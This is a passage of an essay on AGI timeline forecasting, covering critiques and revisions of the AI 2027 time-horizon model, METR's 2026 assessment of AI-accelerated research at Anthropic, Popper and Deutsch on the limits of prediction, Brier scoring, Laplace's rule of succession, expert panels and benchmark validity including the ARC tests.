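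The authors reply to the 15-nanosecond example that a lower starting point should also mean a slower first doubling, because they think the ease of doubling depends on how capable the AI already is. On that view, an AI with a 15-nanosecond horizon would need about 16 years for its next doubling, and the limit would be more than 160 years away. This removes the absurdity, but it also means that a forecaster can't measure *T* and choose *r* separately, since both describe one curve that must also fit the past.

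Their broadest reply is that "vibes+modeling is better than just vibes alone". People have to act on some view of the future. Someone deciding whether to spend three years at law school is relying on a timeline, even if only by assuming that AGI is far away. The authors would rather base such decisions on a flawed model that others can inspect than on an unstated one.

### The revised model

The AI Futures Project released a new model in December 2025. It measures progress mainly by effective computing power, which combines developers' computing power with improvements in their algorithms, and it simulates how AI speeds up research. Its first milestone is an automated coder, reached when a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software. The model still includes the disputed parameter, but as a range of values with a median of 0.92 instead of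 a fixed 0.9.

A simplified calculation shows how much this number matters. Suppose the 80% horizon is one hour, the first doubling takes 4 months, and there is no help from AI.

| Length of each doubling compared with the last | Months to a one-year horizon | Months to a ten-year horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 105% | 57 | 81 |
| 100% (exponential) | 44 | 57 |
| 92% | 30 | 35 |
| 85% | 22 | 24 |

Going from 100% to 92% brings the ten-year horizon forward by almost two years. The whole range in the table covers nearly five years, and METR's data can't rule out much of it.

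Other judgements moved the forecast too. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, moved his median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. He shortened his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 to 4 months, mostly because of METR's new measurements, and lowered the horizon an automated coder would need from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. Unlike the new doubling time, which follows from published data, the lower horizon rests on one person's impression.

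By August the authors themselves had lost some confidence in time horizons. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) lists "huge weaknesses" in the method. Nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does, and disagreement about superexponential growth can lead to vastly different predictions. The authors now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies. This speedup is closer to what they want to forecast, although some of the evidence is self-reported by engineers.

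### The forecasts and the events of 2026

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared their scenario with reality in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. They found that measured quantities had advanced at about 65% of the predicted pace, and in July they raised the figure to about 75%. On that evidence, the scenario was too fast, but much closer than a forecast of stagnation would have been.

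Then in November METR, which Anthropic had given unusual access, reported on the company's research. Its central estimate was that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as in the past (1.3 to 3 times was plausible), and that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate that AI alone was multiplying the pace by about 1.7, which put this acceleration five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at under 4%.

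All the authors now expect a superhuman AI researcher during 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. They define this as the point when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. AI able to automate all white-collar work is much closer to what most people mean by AGI, and the authors give it a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028.

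| Forecast made | Forecaster | Milestone | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Lifland, time-horizon model | Superhuman coder | August 2027 |
| Same model after corrections | Lifland | Superhuman coder | November 2029 |
| Around the start of 2026 | Kokotajlo | Automated coder | Late 2029 |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo | Automated coder | Mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Kokotajlo | Superhuman AI researcher | End of 2028 |
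| November 2026 | All the authors | Superhuman AI researcher | During 2027 |

The milestones differ, so the table isn't a single series, but the dates have clearly moved in both directions. Changing a forecast in response to evidence is reasonable. But the forecasters had given the actual outcome a probability of less than 4%, which suggests that their ranges were too narrow. To get new dates from the old model, they kept only the simulated futures that matched METR's estimate. The median for a superhuman researcher was then February 2027, or somewhat later when they also required slower progress in May. Discarding most of a model's runs is legitimate if the few that remain describe the world correctly, but it works badly if the model missed something, and the forecasters couldn't determine why theirs had gone wrong.

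The evidence behind the change is hard to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of it allowed several interpretations. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the doubled pace appears on the Epoch Capabilities Index, whose spacing is partly a matter of choice. Naam's figures suggest that the scenario is behind schedule. At 80% success, the horizons in the original scenario were more than 110 times as long as those in real work at OpenAI and Google. The scenario can thus appear ahead of schedule, somewhat behind it or far behind it, depending on the measure. It places its central event, a superhuman coder, in March 2027, which is still three months away.

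### What a model adds to a judgement

Such models rest on guesses, but writing a guess down as a calculation exposes its consequences. For instance, titotal noticed that the forecasters had assumed a doubling time of 3 months when estimating one of the gaps, although their own superexponential curve implied about 1.2 months at that stage. If they had only given the date "2027", nobody could have spotted the inconsistency.

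Publishing the code also let outsiders find mistakes that shifted the median by more than two years, and the forecasters paid titotal and Johnson $500 each for finding them. Mowshowitz's *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts* treats the exchange as an example of how a field improves. *The practical value of flawed models* defends the use of imperfect models, even though its writer doubted the superexponential curve enough to set its probability to about zero. Anyone who shares that doubt can do the same and see what date the model gives.

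These models still depend on judgements. Running a simulation 10,000 times shows precisely what the assumptions imply, but not whether they are true. Adding detail can make a forecast less reliable. METR's original chart had only 11 data points for the leading AI models, while titotal counted at least nine parameters in the simpler forecasting model and about five more in the preferred one. With so few data points, forecasters can choose parameter values that give almost any date, and may unknowingly steer towards the one they already expected.

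titotal recommends plans that would work under extreme uncertainty, and declines to offer a rival date. The authors agree about robust plans but point out that "extreme uncertainty" needs numbers too, since spreading the probability evenly over a thousand years would justify ignoring AGI altogether. titotal also expresses confidence that AI won't set off runaway progress through software improvements alone, without giving a model for that prediction. It deserves the same scrutiny as the superexponential curve, and METR's findings at Anthropic count against it to some extent, since they attribute most of the recent acceleration to AI.

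People can judge how far to trust a timeline model by scoring its near-term predictions. The January forecast of a 24-hour horizon was too low, the 2025 scenario was too fast on most measured quantities, and the August 2026 model was too slow on research acceleration. Forecasters can use such results to decide how wide their ranges should be, but can't yet use them to confirm the step from automated coding to AGI, for which every current model relies on judgement.

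## Expert judgement and the limits of prediction

Every current timeline model depends at some point on somebody's judgement, and the philosopher Karl Popper gave a reason to think that no such judgement can be sound. In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), he attacked the belief that scientific laws allow people to foresee the course of history, as Marxists claimed to foresee the end of capitalism. The physicist David Deutsch, a founder of quantum computing, has developed the argument further. Applied to AGI, it runs:

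1. Building AGI requires knowledge that nobody has yet.
2. Nobody can predict future knowledge, because anyone who could predict it would already have it.
3. Therefore nobody can predict when AGI will arrive.

The limits of prediction would still apply if everyone agreed on an exact definition of AGI. In Walker's interview *Against Bayesianism*, Deutsch imagines someone in 1900 trying to forecast the world's energy supply. Physicists had only just discovered radioactivity and didn't know that it could produce energy, so the forecaster would have left out nuclear power. A forecaster who somehow knew that nuclear power was coming would still have been wrong, perhaps concluding that the world would soon burn far less fossil fuel and avoid global warming, because they couldn't have foreseen the movement that turned people against nuclear energy.

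Deutsch distinguishes prediction, which follows from a good explanation, from prophecy, which is a claim to know what nobody can know yet. He told Walker that saying people will solve a problem "within X years" is prophecy. In a passage that the blogger Zender quotes, he also denies that any good explanation can predict even the probability of an outcome that depends heavily on new knowledge. The forum post *Why I no longer find rationalist AI safety arguments* applies this distinction to *AI 2027* and calls such forecasts prophecy, however mathematical they look.

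### Forecasting a discovery without making it

Some forecasters would reject the argument's first premise. They think larger versions of present systems, with many small improvements, will be enough for AGI. If they are right, its arrival depends more on chips and money than on a new idea.

The second line is ambiguous, because to "predict future knowledge" can mean to predict the content of a discovery or only to predict that someone will make it. Popper's contradiction arises only in the first sense. *Popper and the Course of History*, published by Mises Wire, points out that people at the start of the twentieth century predicted television without knowing how to build a set. The article's main objection is that Popper's premise is true only by definition. Its example is a professor who tells students before an exam that they won't know some of the answers, since nobody can know the answer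 to a question they don't know the answer to. The professor's reason is true, but it doesn't show that the exam contains any such questions. The article accepts that unforeseen discoveries will probably shape history, but on the evidence that they have done so before, not as a matter of logic.

In a recent example from mathematics, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, asked its panel of AI experts in 2025 how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. Each of the seven problems carries a million-dollar prize, and six were unsolved at the time. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports a median answer of 60%. The experts could give that answer without knowing any of the missing proofs. In November 2026 AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven.

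People can forecast a quantity without knowing the details behind it. A patent office can estimate how many applications it will receive next year without being able to describe any of the inventions. OpenAI's engineers predicted GPT-4's loss before training finished, although they couldn't have listed what the model would learn.

Popper's argument does restrict how a forecaster can arrive at a date. A builder who knows every stage of a project can add up how long the stages will take. If AGI needs an idea that nobody has had, nobody can list the stages, so the forecaster has to use indirect evidence, such as how fast related abilities have improved. That is a reason to give a wide range rather than none at all. The forecaster of 1900 was also at a disadvantage compared with today's, because nobody then had thought of nuclear power, whereas people have been thinking about human-level machines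 for decades, even if they may not have thought of the way to build one.

Deutsch doesn't always keep to his rule. He praised a book from around 1970 that predicted the Soviet Union wouldn't survive until 1984. He called it correct and "only five years out" (the state dissolved in 1991, seven years after the date), because its author had explained why the system couldn't last. If a good explanation can justify a rough date for the fall of a state, which also depends on what people come to know, it might justify a rough date for AGI. The disagreement is then about whether forecasters have such an explanation. According to Siskin's *Knowledge Creation and AI*, Deutsch has also said that AGI is inevitable but shows no sign of being imminent. Calling AGI inevitable is a strong claim about future knowledge. The lack of signs is an observation about the present, but anyone who infers from it that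 AGI won't arrive within ten years has made the kind of forecast Deutsch forbids.

### What a probability for a single event means

A forecast of "30% by 2035" usually expresses a degree of belief rather than a frequency, since AGI can arrive for the first time at most once. Choices between bets can reveal that degree of belief. Suppose a forecaster can choose between winning a prize if AGI arrives by 2035 and winning the same prize if a ball drawn at random from an urn of 100 is red. If they have no preference when 30 of the balls are red, their probability is 30%.

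Deutsch thinks it is a mistake to treat knowledge as such degrees of belief. He accepts a probability that an asteroid from the main belt will hit the Earth, because astronomers can calculate it from a good explanation. He doesn't accept one for objects from elsewhere in the galaxy, because nobody can estimate it. By that standard the arrival of AGI has no probability either. He is right that a degree of belief isn't a measured property of the world the way the half-life of uranium is. But some people's degrees of belief match events much better than others', and one can check this by scoring them against what happens.

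The simplest method is the Brier score, (*f* − *x*)², where *f* is the forecast, *x* is the outcome and lower scores are better, as with the rain forecasts. The experts disagreed widely on the Millennium question. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, an April 2026 review by the research organisation RAND, reports that a quarter of the answers were 81% or higher and a quarter were 30% or lower. Now that the event has happened, a forecast of 81% scores 0.04, the median of 60% scores 0.16, and 30% scores 0.49.

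Forecasters can't improve their expected score by exaggerating. Someone who believes the probability is *p* but states *f* expects a score of

*p*(1 − *f*)² + (1 − *p*)*f*²,

which is lowest when *f* = *p*. A person who believes 60% expects 0.24 if they say 60%, and 0.40 if they claim to be certain.

An expert's score on a single question is mostly luck, since someone with poor judgement can still happen to give a good forecast. Over many questions the luck tends to cancel out, so the average score measures skill at questions of that kind. To judge an expert's AGI timeline, one also has to know whether that skill carries over to forecasting AGI.

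### How earlier predictions fared

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which 169 superforecasters and specialists answered 172 questions about threats to humanity, some of them about AI. By the time the institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the questions had known outcomes. The table gives the average probabilities that participants had assigned to the AI outcomes that occurred.

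| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | AI specialists |
|---|---|---|
| The observed score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| The observed score on MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| The observed score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off. Todd's later scoring found the same, though in both cases the results aren't independent. But the participants were too optimistic about some other technologies. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50, and they overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air by a factor of at least 30. So one can't correct their forecasts by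 assuming that technology always arrives sooner than they think.

Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. But the typical individual participant didn't beat two simple formulas, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's answers improved accuracy a good deal, but not enough to beat the trend formula. The formulas had an advantage because many questions concerned unlikely events or things that change slowly, and the arrival of AGI might be neither.

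The researchers also compared people's accuracy on these questions with their views on the risk of human extinction and other catastrophes by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, so identifying the best short-term forecasters wouldn't settle who is right about the long term. The comparison concerned risk rather than AGI dates, but it is the closest there is to a direct test of whether a good record helps to choose between long-range views. Another useful test will come in 2030, when the tournament scores a question on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom has affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and AI specialists 9%.

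Older predictions did no better. RAND's review cites an analysis of 95 AI timelines by Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala, who couldn't distinguish experts' forecasts from those of non-experts or from past failures. Forecasters tended to place AGI 15 to 25 years ahead no matter when they wrote, which suggests they weren't learning from events. Recent forecasts have broken this pattern. The Metaculus median fell from about 50 years away in 2020 to about seven in early 2026. That drop is much larger than the time that passed, so forecasters are at least responding to something.

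### The rule of succession

If track records can't identify whose judgement to trust, forecasters might try to do without judgement. Tom Davidson tried something close to this in *Semi-informative Priors over AI Timelines* (2021), starting from a rule Pierre-Simon Laplace devised in the eighteenth century.

Treat each year of AI research as an attempt to build AGI, with the same unknown chance of success every time. Before the first attempt, assume that every value of this chance between 0 and 1 is equally plausible. After *n* failures, the probability that the next attempt also fails is then (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). The probability that the next *m* attempts all fail is

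(*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2) × (*n* + 2)/(*n* + 3) × … × (*n* + *m*)/(*n* + *m* + 1) = (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1),

because each numerator after the first cancels the denominator before it. The chance of at least one success is therefore

*m*/(*n* + *m* + 1).

AI became a research field in 1956, and 70 years had passed without AGI by the end of 2025. Under the rule, the chance of AGI in the next ten years is therefore 10/81, or about 12%. But the methods behind today's systems took off in 2012, when a neural network won a major image-recognition contest. Counting from that year gives only 14 years without AGI, and the chance rises to 10/25, or 40%. Both start dates are defensible, and the rule doesn't help to choose between them.

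The rule also implies, absurdly, that in 1956 there was an even chance of AGI within a year, since it gives 1/2 when *n* = 0 and *m* = 1. Davidson replaced the 1/2 with a much lower chance for the first year. If that chance is 1/(*v* + 1), the formula becomes *m*/(*n* + *m* + *v*), and Laplace's rule is the case *v* = 1.

| Chance assumed for the first year | Next ten years, counting from 1956 | Next ten years, counting from 2012 |
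|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 12% | 40% |
| 1 in 100 | 6% | 8% |
| 1 in 300 | 3% | 3% |

If the first-year chance is low enough, the start date hardly matters, but the answer then depends on the first-year chance. It also depends on what counts as an attempt. If one counts researchers' working years or computing power instead of calendar years, recent years contain far more attempts than the 1950s did, and the coming decade may contain even more, which would raise the probability of AGI arriving in it.

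Judgement is therefore needed again, but the calculation is still a useful starting point. It uses no information about what AI can do, so a forecaster whose estimate is far above or below its range has to cite evidence, such as benchmark results or a specific obstacle. It also partly answers Popper, because it can be done without knowing what the missing discovery is.

### The 2026 expert panel

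The Forecasting Research Institute's panel gives the best recent picture of expert opinion on AGI. Its survey in April and May 2026, reported in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), used the definition that compares AI with professionals in the top tenth of every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panel members will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming this happens, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047.

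People often quote the 2050 date without the condition. An expert with these views would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at 0.8 × 0.5 = 40%, and by 2039 at 0.8 × 0.25 = 20%. Their overall chance would reach 50% when the conditional probability reached 0.5/0.8 = 62.5%. That is halfway between the conditional probabilities for 2050 and 2065, so their unconditional median would be around 2057.

Settling the question by a vote avoids arguments over whether a system meets every detail of the definition. But it means the experts were forecasting their colleagues' opinions as well as the technology. A system might meet the definition in 2040 but not convince most of the panel until 2043, and the members who vote may not be those who answered in 2026.

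The panel also made a nearer-term forecast, of the longest task on which any model would reach an 80% success rate in METR's tests, measured by how long the task takes a person. This horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, so almost all the progress that experts had expected by December had already happened. The experts gave an even chance of the horizon reaching eight hours by 2030, and superforecasters by 2028. In November METR estimated that the newest models succeed half the time on tasks of about a working week. If their 80% horizon is a quarter of that, as it is on METR's curve when *b* = 1, it is already about ten hours. The comparison is rough, because METR had changed its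 tasks in the meantime, but it suggests that the experts again underestimated the pace of progress.

Moving the 2050 date forward in proportion would assume that people who underestimate progress on software tasks underestimate progress towards AGI by a similar amount. But they may have put AGI decades away because they expect trouble with abilities that METR doesn't test.

Some of the panel's answers are also hard to reconcile. On average, experts gave a 35% chance that by 2040 AI will matter at least as much as agriculture did, but their median forecasts imply only about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. AI might transform society without reaching the top tenth in every office occupation, and averages needn't match medians. The wording of a question can also affect the answer, as it did in the 2023 survey.

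### Gaps in the methods

RAND's review treats the lack of ways to check AGI forecasts as the field's basic problem. One result is that nobody knows how much weight to give each of the two main groups of forecasters. AI researchers know the technology but usually haven't trained as forecasters, while superforecasters are skilled at forecasting but usually know less about the technology.

The measurements also have weaknesses. GPT-3 answered about 43% of MMLU's questions correctly in 2020, and GPT-4 reached 86% in 2023. After that, the leading models scored so similarly that the test was barely useful for ranking them. When researchers hid one of the answer options in MMLU questions, GPT-4 guessed the missing option 57% of the time, so the test may have been in its training data. Companies can also be involved in the tests used to judge their models. OpenAI funded the FrontierMath benchmark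 and had access to most of its problems and solutions. The mathematicians who wrote the problems learned this only on the day OpenAI announced its o3 model's results.

The review also finds that single teams or individuals produce most of the influential models and that hardly anyone tries to reproduce their results. titotal's work on *AI 2027* is an exception, and the errors it uncovered support the review's case for more such checks.

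Unlike a forecast of an eclipse, a forecast of AGI can also change the date of the event. A prediction that AGI is near may bring it nearer by attracting money and talent, or delay it by alarming governments. The review compares this with Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles about every two years. Chip companies came to treat the law as a schedule, and Gordon Moore called it more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy.

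RAND's researchers rate the available signals by how consistent and independent they are. They give a high rating to trends in computing power, investment and the general movement towards earlier forecast dates, a medium one to scaling laws, and a low one to any specific year. The high rating for the movement in dates is open to question. The people behind the surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power follow the same product launches and read one another's forecasts, so a shared mistake could move all three together. The researchers nevertheless treat agreement between them as stronger evidence because the methods are independent. They also describe the 2023 survey's question about automating every occupation as a question about economic deployment, although respondents were told to consider only feasibility. Language models wrote most of the review's first draft, and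 the researchers disclose that they had to correct errors in it, including definitions that the models had confused with one another.

### Anthropic's dated forecast

In March 2025 Anthropic wrote in recommendations to the White House that it expected "powerful AI systems" to emerge in late 2026 or early 2027, so people will soon be able to score the forecast. These systems would match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. Dario Amodei, the company's head, had written in an earlier essay that such a system could work alone for days or weeks, and that its developer could run millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed.

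Ryan Greenblatt tried to make the forecast testable in the autumn of 2025, in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* He had to settle the probability first, because Anthropic's wording varied. "We expect" suggests more than 50%, but the document it sent to the government said only that powerful AI "could" emerge by then. He assumed 50%. He then proposed that the forecast will have clearly failed if, at the start of July 2027, AI obviously can't do any of the following:

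- carry out AI research with almost no human help, at least as fast as people would;
- do almost all the scientific research that people could do remotely, for any single company in most fields;
- do the vast majority of remote office jobs.

Greenblatt put the chance of powerful AI by early 2027 at about 6%. Anthropic had given few intermediate predictions, so he compressed the *AI 2027* scenario to work out what a smooth path to powerful AI in March 2027 would look like.

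| Date | What AI would do inside an AI company |
|---|---|
| March 2026 | Makes research engineers 1.8 times as productive and usually completes tasks of one day |
| June 2026 | Makes them almost 3 times as productive and usually completes tasks of two weeks |
| September 2026 | Makes them about 5 times as productive and usually completes tasks of many months |
| December 2026 | Does all or almost all research engineering |
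| February 2027 | Does all or almost all AI research |

It is now December 2026, and two measures of progress give different results. Greenblatt suggested halving METR's 50% horizons to estimate how AI does on a company's own engineering work. A 40-hour horizon becomes 20 hours, or two and a half working days. That is past the milestone for March and far short of the one for June. It also exceeds Greenblatt's forecast of tasks of nearly a day by the end of 2026.

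The pace of research looks much closer to schedule. Lifland and colleagues calculate from METR's report on Anthropic that AI is making the company's progress about 70% faster. Greenblatt had guessed that engineers would need to be about ten times as productive before AI progress sped up that much. If both figures were right, Anthropic would have passed the September milestone. But METR's estimate has a wide range and Greenblatt's conversion is a guess, so this is weak evidence that Anthropic is on schedule.

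The December milestone looks out of reach. The leading models fell short in Epoch AI's and METR's trials on realistic work. The companies have stronger models that outsiders haven't tested, but if one of these companies no longer needed engineers, that would be hard to hide for long.

The forecast is therefore behind schedule but still open. The table shows how the Brier score will treat it.

| Forecast | Score if powerful AI arrives in time | Score if it doesn't |
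|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, if it meant 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Anthropic, if it meant 25% | 0.56 | 0.06 |
| Greenblatt, 6% | 0.88 | 0.004 |

If Anthropic meant 50%, its forecast gets the same score whatever happens, and a miss would be weak evidence by itself, since half of all such forecasts should fail. Omitting the probability is therefore a bigger fault than choosing an early date. Amodei's other predictions are precise, but about the wrong thing. In March 2025 he predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Greenblatt thought that this hadn't come true on time, and that the share of code written by AI was a poor measure of progress. Anthropic's staff reported working only 20% to 40% faster when AI was probably already writing most of their code.

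### Very low probabilities

Greenblatt's 6% is also a forecast, and he gave reasons for it. He argued that powerful AI by early 2027 would require progress far above the trend, and he estimated that breakthroughs large enough to break such a trend come about once a decade. He also said in advance that he would raise the figure to about 15% if AI matched the path through June 2026.

Sceptics who give much lower probabilities need much stronger grounds, and a good track record can't provide them. Suppose a forecaster has called *N* independent events very unlikely and none has happened. If each had probability *p*, the chance of this record would be (1 − *p*)^*N*, which falls to 5% when *N* is about 3/*p*. To support a claim that events of this kind have a chance below 0.1%, the forecaster would therefore need about 3,000 resolved questions without a miss. The 2022 tournament has resolved 38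 questions of all kinds.

Bouchard's estimate of well under 0.1% for AGI by the end of 2032 could be justified only by an explanation of why every route to AGI will fail or take longer. Astronomers can give a tiny probability of an eclipse on a date when the Moon is on the wrong side of the Earth because they understand the mechanism. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance of an Olympiad gold by 2025, and the gold was won, which shows how easily informed people can mistake something they can't picture for something that won't happen. One such surprise doesn't discredit every low forecast, since events with a 2.3% chance sometimes happen. But it is a reason to doubt a forecast twenty times lower on a question that is harder to define.

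Declining to give any number is more consistent with the view that nobody can predict AGI.

### Deciding without a rigorous probability

People who have to make plans can't always decline to forecast. Suppose a government is considering a retraining programme that costs £1 billion and would save £10 billion if AGI arrives by 2035, but nothing otherwise. If the chance of AGI by then is *p*, the expected saving is *p* × £10 billion, which exceeds the cost when *p* is above 10%. A minister who rejects the programme because nobody can know *p* has acted as if *p* were below 10%.

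The example also shows that a decision may need little precision. The government would make the same choice at 20% as at 40%, so it doesn't have to settle whether to count failures from 1956 or 2012 when applying Laplace's rule. But it must still decide whether 3% is more reasonable than 12%, which requires arguments about AI as well as a formula.

Some decision theorists think even this relies too much on probability. The statistician Leonard Savage distinguished small worlds, where people can list the possible outcomes before they act, from large ones, where they have to deal with some outcomes as they arise. Walker mentions the economist Ken Binmore, who follows Savage in holding that calculations like the minister's make sense only in small worlds. The arrival of AGI seems to belong to a large world. For example, the retraining programme might turn out to teach skills that machines also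 acquire, and the £10 billion figure would then be wrong.

As a compromise, RAND's researchers recommend that governments prepare for early AGI as military planners prepare for a crisis over Taiwan. Planners prepare for that crisis without first agreeing on its probability, because it is plausible and would have grave consequences. For AGI, governments would make plans they can change and identify signs that would make them reconsider. Two such signs are AI that completes software projects of several weeks on its own and AI that automates more than half of AI research. At the current doubling time, METR's horizon of about a working week would reach a month in the second half of 2027, though real projects are messier than METR's tests.

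This reduces the need for exact probabilities but doesn't remove it. Governments can't prepare for every plausible danger, so choosing which plans to fund means judging some dangers more likely than others. They can also wait too long for a sign. If a retraining programme takes five years to set up and the sign appears two years before AGI, the government has to start before it sees the sign. It then has to act on a probability that no past record can confirm. It can at least write that probability down, give its reasons and revise it when the evidence changes.

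## What impressive demonstrations show

Evidence that changes people's forecasts often comes from a demonstration. An AI system does something that only very able people could do before, and observers bring their dates for AGI forward. They reason roughly as follows:

1. An AI system does X.
2. People need general intelligence to do X.
3. Therefore the system has general intelligence, or is close to having it.

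The argument isn't valid, because its second premise is only about people. The conclusion requires assuming that nothing could do X without general intelligence. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter assumed this about chess in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), where he guessed that any program able to beat everyone at chess would be generally intelligent. Deep Blue, which could only play chess, beat the world champion in 1997.

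The same inference works well for people. An employer can assume that an applicant with a physics degree is also able to write a letter and follow instructions, because these abilities usually occur together in people. Researchers have to find out how far they occur together in machines.

### Dreyfus, Brooks and Mitchell

From the 1960s on, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus accused AI researchers of mistaking a first success for progress towards their goal. In *A History of First Step Fallacies* (2012), he described their belief that every improvement in a program, however small, is a step along a continuous path to human-level AI. His brother Stuart compared this to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the Moon.

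The comparison shows that a method's early success doesn't guarantee that it will eventually reach its goal, but it doesn't help anyone tell which methods will. Robert Goddard's first liquid-fuelled rocket rose only about 12 metres in 1926, lower than many trees, yet rockets later reached the Moon. A sceptic who borrows Dreyfus's argument still needs a reason to think that present methods will fall short of AGI.

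In *The Seven Deadly Sins of AI Predictions* (2017), the roboticist Rodney Brooks distinguished performance from competence. If someone says that a photograph shows people playing frisbee in a park, listeners assume that the speaker also knows what shape a frisbee is, roughly how far people can throw one and whether it is edible. In 2017 a program could write the same caption without being able to answer any of these questions. Today's models answer them easily, but people can still infer too much from more advanced performances, for instance by assuming that a model that proves theorems could also manage a research group.

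The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell listed four fallacies in *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think* (2021). The first is Dreyfus's. The second is to assume that whatever is hard for people is also hard for machines. People admire skill at mathematics because it is rare, but hardly anyone admires a child for clearing a table, which is still difficult for robots. The third is to use names that overstate what a machine can do. When researchers call a test "reading comprehension", a high score sounds like proof that the machine understands what it reads. The fourth is to believe that intelligence is all in the brain and needs no body. That belief is more an open question than a fallacy, and a forecaster who defines AGI by work at a computer doesn't have to settle it.

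### What a score measures

A benchmark scores a demonstration, but the score is informative only if the test has construct validity, meaning that it measures the ability it is meant to measure. For *Measuring What Matters* (Bean et al., 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models. About half targeted abstract qualities such as reasoning without defining them clearly. Only 16% of the studies used statistical methods to compare models, so many reported differences could be due to chance.

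Accuracy can be misleading even on a carefully built test. In *Do AI Models Perform Human-like Abstract Reasoning Across Modalities?*, Beger, Mitchell and colleagues (2025) gave models grid puzzles similar to Chollet's and asked them for both the answer and the rule they had found. When the models received the grids as text, the best were as accurate as people, but their rules relied on superficial features far more often than people's did, so accuracy alone overstated their reasoning ability. When they received pictures, their accuracy fell sharply, but accuracy alone understated their ability because they often stated the right rule and then failed to apply it.

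Test questions can also leak into the training data. In *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025) checked for this by giving models the description of a software fault from SWE-bench, but not the code, and asking which file contained the fault. The best result was 76% on projects in the benchmark and 53% on other projects, which suggests that the models remembered some of the material. If a model can solve 60% of a test's questions without having seen the answers, memorising the answers to a random quarter of them raises its score to 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.60 = 70%.

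### The ARC tests

Chollet designed his puzzles to make memorising useless, and AI took about five years to beat them. He later co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation, which has produced two harder versions. Its *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes both. ARC-AGI-2, from March 2025, keeps the coloured grids but requires several steps of reasoning, so people take about five minutes per task instead of 30 seconds.

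ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, is a set of small video games without instructions. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and has at most seven kinds of action. It must discover what the actions do and what counts as winning, then plan how to win. The foundation built the games to test exploration and goal-setting, which static puzzles don't require.

A system's score on a level it completes is

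(*h*/*a*)²,

where *a* is the number of actions it took and *h* is the number a reference human player took. There is a cap on the credit for beating people. A system that needs 20 actions where the person needed 10 gets 25%, and one that needs 100 gets 1%. The foundation stops a system after about five times the human number of actions, so every completed level earns at least about 4%. The best score at launch, 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, therefore means that it completed at most about an eighth of the levels, with later levels counting for more.

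The foundation says people can solve all the games, meaning that at least two of the ten members of the public who tried each game completed it. A typical person would therefore probably fail some of them.

Scores on both tests rose quickly.

| Date | Model | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3, standard setup | ARC-AGI-3, adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | OpenAI o3 | 3% | – | – |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% | – | – |
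| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | – | 0.5% | – |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 95.0% | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 95.8% | 70.3% | 100% |

The o3 score comes from Chollet and colleagues' 2025 paper on ARC-AGI-2, and the December score comes from ARC Prize. Most of the recent scores are in ARC Prize's *Results*, while Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the 70.3% in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. Progress was slower on small budgets. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best of 1,455 teams in the 2025 competition reached 24% on ARC-AGI-2.

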